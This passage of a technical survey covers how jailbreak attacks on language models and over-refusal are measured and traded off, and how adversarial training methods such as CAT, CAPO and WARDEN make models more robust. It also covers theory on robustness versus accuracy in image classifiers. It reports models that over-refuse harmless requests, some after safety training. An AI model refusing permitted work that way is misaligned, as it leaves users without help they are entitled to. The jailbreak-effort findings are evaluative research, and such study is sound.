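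Some researchers combine the attack success rate and the over-refusal rate into one score. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) averages them with equal weights, so lower is better. A model that refuses everything and one that complies with everything both score 50. The choice of weights can change which model scores better. For example, if model A has an attack success rate of 2% and an over-refusal rate of 20%, and model B has 10% and 4%, equal weights give A a score of 11 and B a better score of 7. If attack success gets 80% of the weight, A scores better, with 5.6 to B's 8.8. Reporting both rates lets readers apply their own weights.

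### What a reported rate depends on

An attack success rate depends on the prompt set, the attacker's effort, the number of attempts and the judge. Ri and colleagues left out the standard sets of harmful prompts because the models they studied already refused nearly all of them. Over-refusal tests usually consist of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so a 20% refusal rate on one doesn't mean the model refuses a fifth of everyday requests.

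Refusals also depend on the language of the request. Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, wrote the same harmful requests as jailbreaks in English and Korean, with American or Korean institutions and places. Models generally gave less harmful content in Korean, whereas earlier studies had found that translation weakens refusals. When the requests were made directly, without the jailbreak wording, the effect shrank for closed models and reversed for open ones, so part of it came from how well the jailbreaks worked in each language.

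The measured success rate of attacks can rise several-fold when the attacker makes more effort. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 2.19% of the time with a single message and 11.16% over a conversation of several turns. For GPT-5.4, the rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68%, so the gap between the two models grew from about half a percentage point to 13.5 points. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, instead estimates how much a reliable jailbreak would cost an attacker. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that this cost varies more than a hundredfold across four leading models.

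Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an attacker's prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. If every prompt has a 10% chance of success on each attempt, about 41% of prompts will succeed at least once in five independent attempts. If a tenth of prompts always succeed and the rest never do, that share stays at 10%. The average success rate over five attempts is 10% in both cases, so it doesn't show how well a persistent attacker would do.

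The judge is usually another language model or a set of classifiers. Ri and colleagues use four classifiers and count a reply as a refusal if at least three agree. A two-to-two tie counts as compliance, which raises the attack success rate and lowers the over-refusal rate. *RefusalBench* (2026), a benchmark of biological research prompts, includes 15 control prompts that a model should refuse. Its classifier searches the first 600 characters of these replies for refusal phrases, so it would miss the compliance in a reply that begins with a refusal and then complies. The benchmark sets a target of refusing at least 95% of the control prompts, which means all 15.

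### FORTRESS

*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, measures both kinds of error. It contains 500 adversarial prompts on weapons, political violence and crime, each paired with a harmless prompt on a similar topic. For example, the harmless prompt might ask for the history of a robbery, and the adversarial one for a plan to repeat it.

Experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions for each adversarial prompt, asking whether a reply contains particular harmful details. Three language models answer each question, and the majority answer counts. A reply's risk score is the percentage of questions answered yes, so two out of five gives 40. The average risk score is the mean over all adversarial prompts, and the over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refuses. The risk score differs from an attack success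 rate because it gives partial credit. A score of 20 could mean that the model answers a fifth of the prompts in full or that it reveals a fifth of the harmful details on every prompt.

These are some of the scores on the leaderboard, Scale AI's *Fortress*. Lower is better in both columns.

| Model | Average risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.0 | 21.1 |
| o3 | 16.0 | 7.4 |
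| Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) | 18.1 | 5.2 |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 24.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.4 | 13.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.0 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.2 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June version) | 61.7 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.4 | 0.5 |

Of the 26 models scored on both risk and refusal of harmless prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the lowest risk score but refuses about one harmless prompt in five. DeepSeek R1 refuses almost none but has by far the highest risk score. Both are on the Pareto front. Claude 3.5 Haiku is not, because Claude 4 Opus does better on both measures.

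These models date from 2024 and 2025. For newer models, the leaderboard's comparison chart gives risk scores of 20.2 for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.5 for Claude Opus 4.6 run without thinking, but it doesn't show over-refusal. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) gives both risk and over-refusal scores for a newer model. Palmyra x6 has a risk score of 33.0 and an over-refusal score of 3.6 with the system message that the developer adds to every conversation, while the base model's risk score is 41.6. The report used a different judge, so its figures aren't comparable with the leaderboard's.

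Knight and colleagues found that their judges agreed with human graders 89% of the time. Mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel in an average, but they could still matter a good deal for a model with a risk score of 13. The three judges (o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) are also among the models ranked. FORTRESS uses only single-message prompts, so it doesn't measure the multi-turn weakness that Cisco reports. Attackers can also use more than one model. When Knight and colleagues took the highest risk score from any model on each prompt, the average was 89.0, compared with 78.1 for the worst single model.

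Lee and colleagues' Korean version weights each question from 1 to 3 by severity. A reply that contains one detail of weight 3 and omits two of weight 1 scores 60, instead of the 33 it would score with equal weights.

### How firm the trade-off is

The leaderboard scores give a correlation of about −0.6 between risk and over-refusal across the 26 models that have both. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audited 21 models with a different set of prompts and found almost no correlation (−0.03). Over-refusal ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%, and the model with the highest rate, Airavata, still complied with 11.70% of harmful requests.

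The two results are compatible. Models that are better at recognising harm make fewer mistakes of both kinds, which can hide the trade-off in a comparison of very different models. A developer who only makes one model more cautious would still expect it to refuse more harmless requests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores look like the result of making Claude 3.5 Sonnet less cautious, since over-refusal is much lower and risk is much higher. Claude 4 Opus improved on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both respects.

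Over-refusal can make even a very capable model score poorly. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) compared Anthropic's Fable 5 with three other models. On every benchmark where Fable 5 refused a noticeable share of the questions, it had the lowest raw accuracy but the highest accuracy on the questions it answered. Excluding refused questions could inflate a model's accuracy if it refuses the hard ones. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, that doesn't seem to be the main explanation for Fable 5's higher accuracy, because all three other models correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 missed.

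### Training on adversarial prompts

The most direct training method follows the min-max approach used for images. An attack searches for a version of a harmful prompt that the current model is likely to comply with, and the model is then trained to refuse it. Mazeika and colleagues did this in 2024 with a method called R2D2. One term in its loss raises the probability of a safe reply to the attacked prompt, another lowers the probability of a particular harmful reply, and the third is the ordinary loss on a separate set of useful conversations.

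The third term preserves usefulness. Mazeika and colleagues found that without it the model could learn to refuse everything, because neither of the first two terms rewards answering a harmless question.

Even with that term, R2D2 produced a model that refused harmless requests. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, found that it refused "Tell me a story". The harmful prompts in its training data were mostly commands of the same grammatical form, and the model had learned to react to the form. Common capability tests had missed this because they leave out the chat template, the markers that a chat application puts around each message. The model refused far more often with the template than without it, and testers had used the template when measuring its safety but not its usefulness.

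Searching over text also takes a lot of computation. Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2 needed 2,565 forward passes through the model to find one adversarial prompt, and that one parameter update took 1,568 seconds on a single graphics processor. At that rate, its 2,000 updates would take about 36 days.

### Training on embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues avoid the search over text by attacking the model's embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers into which a language model converts each token before processing it. These numbers can change by small amounts, so the norm ball and projected gradient descent become usable again. For a harmful prompt x with embeddings E(x), the attack looks for the change δ that makes a chosen harmful reply most likely, while moving each token's embedding by at most ε. In Fu and Wang (2026), *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training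 for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, the objective of this method, CAT, is to minimise:

−α · E[ log( p(safe reply | E(x) + δ) / p(harmful reply | E(x) + δ) ) ] − E[ log p(good reply | ordinary prompt) ]

The first average is over harmful prompts, and the second is over ordinary conversations, to preserve usefulness. If the attacked model gives the safe reply a probability of 0.2 and the harmful one 0.4, the first term is 0.69α. If training changes these probabilities to 0.8 and 0.01, the term falls to −4.4α. It can fall without limit as the harmful reply becomes less likely, so Xhonneux and colleagues largely switch off each part of the loss once it passes a cut-off.

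Their second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It measures how much training has raised the log-probability of the safe reply relative to the harmful one, and penalises the squared difference between this increase and a fixed target. The finite target discourages the model from drifting far from its original behaviour.

Each embedding attack took ten forward and ten backward passes, and an update took 3.2 seconds. An R2D2 update took about 490 times as long, but its batches were four times as large, so R2D2 took about 120 times as long per example. Fu and Wang's CAT runs on models with seven or eight billion parameters took 13 to 16 minutes each.

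It is not obvious why fine-tuning against embedding attacks should help against text attacks. The largest permitted change was only 5% to 10% of the length of a typical embedding, which may be too small to turn one token's embedding into another's. The attack does matter, since Xhonneux and colleagues found that the same fine-tuning without it produced no gain in robustness. Fu and Wang offer a possible explanation by proving, for a simplified linear model that solves regression problems, an upper bound on the error under input attacks that falls as the embedding radius grows. But the bound also contains a constant that doesn't shrink, and a chat model is far from linear, so the proof is suggestive at most.

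### Training on internal activations

Latent adversarial training applies the same idea to the network's hidden layers by perturbing their activations. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a related method. It identifies internal directions that the model relies on to refuse, then suppresses them during training so that the model has to learn another way to refuse. The aim is for the model to still refuse if one mechanism fails. The training loss includes harmless prompts, with the original model's helpful answers as targets, and a weight λ sets the balance between safety and usefulness.

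There is some evidence that refusals depend on a decision made early and in few places. Ri and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state at the first token of its visible reasoning. On four open models, it predicted with up to 88% balanced accuracy whether the final reply would be a refusal. Switching reasoning on left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, and no model improved on both attack success and over-refusal. The training-based defences they tested mostly pushed models towards over-refusal. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reports better results from reasoning. It trains a model to consider unsafe readings of a request without letting them decide the answer, and it reports less over-refusal than an earlier approach, along with better resistance to attacks.

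Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written safety reasoning, and preference optimisation on three open models. They wanted refusal that doesn't depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general capability, and behaviour that small edits can correct. No method achieved all three goals.

### Measured gains and losses

Fu and Wang trained six small open models and attacked each with 100 harmful prompts, five times per prompt. They measured usefulness by how often another language model preferred the trained model's answers to those of an older reference model, adjusting for length. The attack success rates below are averages over six attacks, calculated from their results. ER-CAT, their own variant, adds a penalty on the spread of the embedding matrix's singular values.

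| Model | Attack success: original / CAT / ER-CAT | Win rate: original / CAT / ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1% / 7.6% / 10.9% | 76.9% / 36.7% / 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% / 4.9% / 5.8% | 91.0% / 15.8% / 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2% / 12.4% / 5.7% | 86.7% / 67.5% / 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% / 2.1% / 2.5% | 86.0% / 45.7% / 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8% / 12.5% / 9.0% | 91.1% / 77.1% / 74.1% |
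| Gemma-2B | 21.7% / 6.1% / 6.3% | 64.0% / 41.8% / 40.4% |

CAT made every model much harder to attack but also much less useful. Before CAT, Mistral's answers beat the reference model's nine times out of ten; afterward, they lost more than eight times out of ten. The win rate doesn't show how much of the drop came from refusals rather than worse answers.

Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT balances robustness and usefulness better than CAT. That is fair for Vicuna and Llama-2, but with ER-CAT, Llama-3.1 and Gemma are less useful and slightly more attacks on them succeed. Fu and Wang also weighted the adversarial loss differently, with α set to 0.5 in CAT and 0.1 in ER-CAT. The smaller weight on safety could by itself explain the better answers from Vicuna and Mistral, especially since changing the strength of the new penalty made little consistent difference.

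*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) reports over-refusal separately. Its method, WARDEN, gives more weight to the adversarial examples with the highest losses, much as group DRO does for groups. Each example's weight is proportional to exp(loss/τ), where τ is a temperature that the algorithm adjusts during training. For two examples with losses of 0 and 2, the weights are 12% and 88% at τ = 1 and 45% and 55% at τ = 10. WARDEN can be added to CAT, CAPO or MixAT, which trains on both adversarial prompts and embeddings.

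| Model and training | Attack success, four attacks | Harmless requests refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 85.6% | 0% | 59.1% |
| CAPO | 22.6% | 2.5% | 58.2% |
| CAPO with WARDEN | 12.1% | 52.5% | 56.5% |
| MixAT | 1.3% | 2.5% | 57.5% |
| MixAT with WARDEN | 0% | 0% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 5.0% | 0% | 64.9% |
| CAT | 6.3% | 0% | 64.2% |
| CAT with WARDEN | 0% | 35.0% | 63.6% |
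| MixAT with WARDEN | 1.3% | 0% | 63.5% |

A model can start refusing harmless requests with little change in its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The Llama-3 model with zero attack success refused 14 of 40 simple harmless requests, but its MMLU score fell by only 1.4 points. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues call these refusals the main exception to their good results, but the Zephyr model trained with CAPO and WARDEN refused more than half of the harmless requests.

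MixAT with WARDEN did best, with almost no successful attacks and no refusals of harmless requests on either model. But the test used only 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts, so an attack that failed on all 40 harmful prompts could still have a true success rate of about 7%, at the 95% confidence level. The harmless prompts were simple requests for a story, which give little evidence of how the models handle harmless questions that sound dangerous, like those in FORTRESS.

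### Attacks not seen in training

Training only on embeddings does not expose a model to text attacks, so the falls in attack success above are evidence of some transfer, though it is uneven. In Zhang, Birrell and colleagues' tests, CAT lowered Mistral's attack success rate to 2.5% for three attacks but only to 32.5% for the fourth. On Llama-3, the fourth attack's success rate rose from 10% before CAT training to 22.5% after it, a difference of five prompts out of 40. Xhonneux and colleagues likewise found that one automated attack still often succeeded against two of their CAT-trained models, although CAPO resisted it better.

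Zhang, Birrell and colleagues acknowledge that giving extra weight to difficult training examples doesn't guarantee robustness against attacks substantially different from those in the training data. The same limit applies to unanticipated perturbations of images. A better or adaptive attack could also succeed more often than the attacks used to measure robustness.

Xhonneux and colleagues suggest that embedding attacks could reduce the computation needed for such testing, because a model's loss under them had a correlation of 0.99 with its loss under a strong text attack. But their p-value of 0.0075 suggests that they had only four data points, and the models were all variants of Gemma trained with CAPO. The result supports using embedding attacks to choose between similar models during development, but the chosen model still needs testing against several kinds of text attack.

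## Whether robustness must cost accuracy

Most of the robust networks described so far were less accurate on unmodified inputs than ordinarily trained ones. On CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity radius of 8/255, adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy by about ten percentage points. Researchers agree about this loss but not about its cause. Some argue that the data make it impossible for any classifier to be both highly accurate and robust. Others think that such a classifier exists but that a training set of ordinary size doesn't contain enough information to find it. It is also possible that the training set contains enough information but current training methods fail to use it.

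What an engineer can do about the drop in accuracy from robust training depends on its cause. If the data make the drop unavoidable, the engineer can only decide how much accuracy to give up. If training sets are too small, more data should reduce the drop, and if the training methods cause it, better methods should.

### A distribution that forces a choice

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, gave the best-known argument that data can force the loss. Their distribution closely resembles the one that Tramèr and Boneh used for several norms. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One reliable feature equals the label with probability p, and each of d weak features leans slightly towards the label:

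x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

x₂, …, x_{d+1} ~ N(ηy, 1)

Suppose p is 0.95 and there are 10,000 weak features with η = 0.03. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of ±0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label's 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses the weak features can therefore be much more accurate than one that relies on x₁.

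As in Tramèr and Boneh's example, an L-infinity attacker can reverse the weak features but not the reliable one. A radius of 2η, here 0.06, is enough to make the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ is limited under this attack to

robust accuracy ≤ δ × p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has δ = 0.01, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%.

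The factor comes from inputs on which the reliable feature indicates one label and the weak features indicate the other. Such inputs make up about 5% of clean data, where the weak features give the correct label, but about 95% of data under attack, where the reliable feature does. A classifier can't distinguish natural disagreements from those the attacker creates, so it has to treat them alike. If it follows the weak features on a share q of these inputs, its clean accuracy is about 95% + 5% × q, and its robust accuracy is at most 95% × (1 − q).

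| Disagreements decided by the weak features | Clean accuracy | Highest robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 95% |
| 20% | 96% | 76% |
| 80% | 99% | 19% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

Each point of clean accuracy above 95% lowers the limit on robust accuracy by 19 points. The theorem covers every possible classifier, so more training data would not raise the limit.

The argument depends on three premises: the reliable feature is sometimes wrong, the weak features supply the missing information, and the attacker can reverse them. With p = 1, a classifier could use the reliable feature alone and be perfect on both measures. With a radius of 0.01 instead of 0.06, the attacker could lower the average of the weak features only from 0.03 to 0.02, and a classifier that used them would still be 97.7% accurate.

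Tsipras and colleagues also looked for signs of the effect in real images. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 92.2% with ordinary training to 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6% with adversarial training at radii of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. At 8/255, adding unmodified images to each training batch raised clean accuracy to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.9% to 37.6%. They then trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels very weakly correlated with the label, whereas adversarial training gave no weight to any pixel below a certain correlation. This result fits their account, but it doesn't show that weak features explain the loss in a deep network trained on photographs.

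### Whether the attack changes the right answer

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attack in this distribution doesn't produce proper adversarial examples. A calculation with the numbers above shows why. If an input's label and reliable feature are both +1, its weak features average about −0.03 after the attack. If the distribution had produced an input with these feature values naturally, the odds would be more than three million to one that its label was −1, so even an observer who knew the distribution perfectly would change their answer.

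Whether that counts as a failure depends on what defines the correct label. Tsipras and colleagues keep the label from before the attack, which is the sensible choice if someone has altered the pixels of a photograph of a cat, because the animal is still a cat. If the label instead means the most probable class given the pixels, the attack has changed it, and the classifier's changed prediction is correct.

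Settling the dispute therefore requires finding out whether images contain information that improves accuracy but that tiny pixel changes can reverse. Tsipras and colleagues think they may. They note that people are less accurate than machine-learning models on some benchmarks, and suggest that the models use brittle features that people ignore.

### Distances between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that real image classes are too far apart for robustness to conflict with accuracy. They measured the L-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances they found, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

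| Dataset | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Usual attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

The figures leave out a few faulty images, such as duplicates with contradictory labels. Every distance is more than twice the attack radius, so balls of that radius around images of different classes don't overlap.

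Yang and colleagues prove that if whole classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust up to radius r. The classifier they construct picks the class nearest to the input. On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between classes is 0.212, or about 54 brightness levels. If that separation held for every possible image, an image of a cat would be at distance 0 from the cats and at least 54 from every other class. An attacker who changes each pixel by up to 8 levels can change these distances by at most 8. The attacked image would still be within 8 of the cats and at least 46 from any other class, so the prediction would stay the same.

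The proof is sound, but the measurements don't establish its premise. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples, while the theorem is about whole distributions. They also note that the distribution used by Tsipras and colleagues isn't separated, because normal distributions have infinite tails and the two classes overlap. But a sample from it would easily pass the same test. Among 50,000 inputs with 10,000 weak features each, the smallest L-infinity distance between inputs with opposite labels would be about 4.4, more than 70 times the attack radius of 0.06. The distance is this large because two inputs with thousands of coordinates almost always differ greatly in at least one. The same is true of photographs, so large distances between them don't show that an accurate and robust classifier exists.

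Human vision is better evidence that a classifier can be both robust and accurate. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) argue in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that people are such classifiers if they can't perceive the permitted perturbations. This shows that robustness and accuracy are compatible up to human accuracy, but it doesn't rule out Tsipras and colleagues' suggestion that the last few points of a network's clean accuracy come from features people don't use.

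### Training images and new images

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, an adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of CIFAR-10 training images correctly without an attack and about 93.5% under a PGD attack. On test images, the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%. The network was both highly accurate and highly robust on its training images, so most of the problem lies in generalising to new ones.

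They then added dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to discourage memorisation. With TRADES at β = 3, dropout improved both measures on both datasets tested.

| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ordinary with dropout | 96.66% | 1.52% |
| SVHN, TRADES | 91.85% | 54.37% |
| SVHN, TRADES with dropout | 94.10% | 62.41% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 93.81% | 0.00% |
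| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 85.55% | 46.63% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES with dropout | 86.43% | 49.01% |

On SVHN, dropout roughly halved the loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it recovered less than one point, and the network's clean accuracy remained more than seven points below that of an ordinarily trained network. With plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, dropout raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but slightly lowered robust accuracy. Some of the gain may come from reducing robust overfitting, which Rice and colleagues reduced by stopping training early.

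Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current methods and is not inherent. Their results show that the methods can improve, but not that better methods would eliminate the trade-off. Robust training also makes a network's outputs change more slowly as the input changes. This kind of smoothness helps linear classifiers generalise, but the smoothest networks in their experiments had some of the largest gaps between training and test accuracy. They have no explanation for this.

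*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion using certified accuracy, which doesn't depend on the strength of an attack. The paper argues that the difficulty is learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

### Classifiers that are too simple

A classifier that is both accurate and robust might exist but be more complex than the ones engineers train. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) proves that this can happen. In its first example, every coordinate of the input is +1 or −1 and matches the label with probability 0.51. With 40,000 coordinates, the sum has a mean of +800 or −800, depending on the label, and a standard deviation of about 200, so its sign almost always matches the label.

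An attacker who can move each coordinate by 0.5 can shift the sum by 20,000, which easily reverses its sign. But the attack can't turn a +1 into a −1. A classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1, whichever is nearer, undoes the attack, so its robust accuracy equals its clean accuracy.

A linear classifier can't round, so it has to choose between accuracy and robustness. If it uses a single coordinate, it is right 51% of the time with or without the attack. If it adds up five, its clean accuracy rises to 51.9%, but it withstands the attack only when at least four of the five match the label, which happens 20% of the time. Using more coordinates keeps raising clean accuracy and lowering robust accuracy. Nakkiran proves a general limit for linear classifiers that give each coordinate a weight of 0 or 1:

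robust error + (clean error)^γ ≥ 1

Here γ is a positive constant that depends on the radius but not on the number of coordinates. As the clean error approaches zero, the robust error must approach 100%.

Nakkiran admits that a rounding step is an unsatisfying example of complexity, so he constructs a harder problem. The input is a string of random bits preceded by one small number that reveals the label. The label is also a function of the bits, but no fast algorithm can compute that function better than by guessing. An ordinary classifier reads the small number and is always right. An attacker can erase that number, so a robust classifier has to compute the difficult function, which takes exponentially more time.

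He concedes that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature, but a function that is merely too hard for networks of a certain size would have the same effect. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks sometimes failed completely under adversarial training, which is consistent with this. Raghunathan and colleagues reply that modern networks have enough capacity to fit even random labels, so limited capacity doesn't fully explain the results. Their reply weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, because a network that can memorise 50,000 training images may still be unable to represent a function that is correct on all other images.

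Nakkiran distinguishes his hypothesis from a computational one proposed by Bubeck and colleagues, who constructed a task for which a robust classifier exists but, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn it. If image recognition were like this task, a larger network would not be enough to learn a robust classifier efficiently.

### How far the boundary moves

A result from October 2026 puts no limit on complexity and bounds how far robustness can move a classifier's decision boundary. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, compare two ideal classifiers for a two-class problem. One is the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible clean error. The other has the lowest possible robust error at radius ε. They call the distance between the two decision boundaries geometric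 accuracy and prove that, within any bounded region,

distance ≤ C₀√ε if the Bayes boundary may have corners

distance ≤ C₁ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth

Halving the radius halves the bound if the boundary is smooth, but lowers it by about 29% if the boundary has corners. An earlier bound from two members of the same group was proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)), where ε is the radius and d is the number of coordinates. For a CIFAR-10 image and a radius of 8/255, that expression is 0.999, so the earlier bound hardly depended on the radius.

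The theorem from Tsipras and colleagues covers any classifier, although Morris and colleagues, contrasting it with their own, describe it as covering only linear ones. The two results are compatible because the newer theorem assumes that the inputs of each class have a continuous probability density, and that one class overtakes the other at a definite rate as an input crosses the boundary. The distribution that Tsipras and colleagues used doesn't meet these conditions, because one of its features has only two possible values.

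The theorem also provides little information about photographs. In the smooth case, the constant C₁ grows in proportion to the number of coordinates. For CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, the number of coordinates times the radius is about 96, while no two images are more than 1 apart in the L-infinity norm. The bound is therefore informative only if the rest of the constant is below about 0.01. Even knowing how far the boundary moves wouldn't determine the loss of accuracy, which also depends on how many inputs lie in the region it crosses.

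Morris and colleagues extend the result to finite samples, but their extension requires a number of examples that grows roughly as ε^(−Cd), where ε is the radius, d is the number of coordinates and C is between 1.5 and 3. With only ten coordinates, a radius of 0.1 and C = 2, that is about 10²⁰ examples.

### How correct data can raise clean error

Raghunathan and colleagues show that when the training sample is small, adding correctly labeled examples can make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. They use this to explain why adversarial training, which adds perturbed images with correct labels, can reduce accuracy even when the classes don't overlap and the model isn't too simple.

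Their example is a linear model with three weights, which predicts a number instead of a class. The true weights are (1, 0, 1), and the training set contains one input, (0, 0, 1), whose correct answer is 1. Many sets of weights give this answer, and the training rule picks the one with the smallest Euclidean length, (0, 0, 1). Its first weight is off by 1, and the other two are correct.

Adding the input (1, 1, 0), whose correct answer is also 1, requires the first two weights to sum to 1. The shortest solution splits that total equally, giving (0.5, 0.5, 1). The first weight is now closer to its correct value, but the second, which was correct before, is off by 0.5.

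An error in a coordinate's weight matters more when that coordinate varies more in new inputs. If the coordinates are uncorrelated with mean zero, and the first two have variances 1 and 10, the extra example raises the mean squared error from 1 × 1² = 1 to 1 × 0.5² + 10 × 0.5² = 2.75. With these true weights, the extra example increases this error whenever the variance of the second coordinate is more than three times that of the first.

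The harm comes from favoring short weight vectors among the solutions that fit the data, regardless of which directions matter in new inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that extra data can't raise the clean error if all directions matter equally, or if the examples are varied enough to determine every weight. A third example, (1, −1, 0) with the answer 1, would give the true weights and remove the error.

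If this explanation is right, the loss of clean accuracy should shrink as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training on CIFAR-10 did narrow with more labelled images. Tsipras and colleagues instead found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few examples and reduced it when there were many. They saw the improvement mainly on MNIST and less on CIFAR-10, so the datasets may account for some of the disagreement. Both groups used subsets of ordinary benchmarks, and neither trend shows what would happen with unlimited data.

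### Robust self-training

If the problem is a shortage of examples, unlabelled inputs can help. Robust self-training first trains an ordinary model on the labelled data and uses it to label many unlabelled inputs. It then trains a robust model on both sets, which keeps the robust model's predictions on ordinary inputs close to the ordinary model's.

In the three-weight example, the unlabelled inputs show that the second coordinate varies much more than the first. The method chooses weights that fit both labelled examples while changing the ordinary model's predictions on typical inputs as little as possible. Since a change to the second weight now counts ten times as much as a change to the first, the solution is about (0.91, 0.09, 1). Its clean error is 0.09, compared with 1 for the ordinary model and 2.75 for the model trained on the extra example without unlabelled inputs.

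Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, for linear regression without noise, robust self-training never has a higher clean error than ordinary training, and that its robust error is as low as its clean error. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) tests robust self-training on a curve-fitting problem in which the true function is a staircase. A straight line fits the overall trend from a few points, but forcing the model to fit the flat steps around those points makes it less accurate elsewhere. The straight line can still label new points well, and robust self-training with those labels mostly eliminates the trade-off.

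The method depends on the ordinary model labelling the unlabelled inputs well, and on those inputs resembling the ones that matter. On CIFAR-10, with extra images from a larger collection, it improved both clean and robust accuracy over adversarial training at every size of labelled set. That comparison doesn't show that the method matched the clean accuracy of ordinary training. Yang and colleagues tested a version without unlabelled images, and its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 83.9% and 85.1%, about nine points below ordinary training. This is a weak test because it leaves out the extra images that are supposed to solve the problem.

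### When the metric demands too much

A badly chosen metric can also create a conflict between robustness and accuracy. If the perturbation radius is so large that the ball around a handwritten 3 includes images of an 8, a classifier must mislabel those images as 3s to count as robust.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, attacked models by exploiting this excessive invariance. They made small changes to inputs that altered the true class, according to human labellers, but left the model's prediction the same, which is the reverse of an ordinary attack. These attacks broke leading adversarially trained and certified models. Some of the changes were within the radius in which a model was provably robust, so the model was guaranteed to keep its original prediction even though that prediction was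 now wrong.

They also show that defending against ordinary attacks makes a model more vulnerable to these. They trace the problem to features that predict the label in a dataset but are more robust than the label itself. For example, if every photograph of a boat in a dataset had a blue background, a model could rely on the background and keep predicting "boat" after any small change to the boat, including one that turned it into something else.

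The argument from distances has another limit. A dataset may contain no image of another class within a given radius of a photograph, even though such an image is possible. The nearest-class construction would assign that image to the wrong class, and no test on the dataset would reveal the error. Tramèr and colleagues' argument is strongest at large radii. It explains the usual loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 less convincingly, because changing each pixel by up to 8 levels out of 255 rarely alters what a photograph shows.

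*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) makes a subtler version of the criticism, which applies even when the most likely class stays the same. If p(y|x) is the true probability of each label given an input, and q(y|x) is the model's estimate, the usual robust error measures the largest difference, over permitted x′, between

p(y|x) and q(y|x′)

The model has to report the original input's probabilities throughout the ball, even where the true ones are different. The proposed replacement, called SCORE, compares the two at the same point:

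p(y|x′) and q(y|x′)

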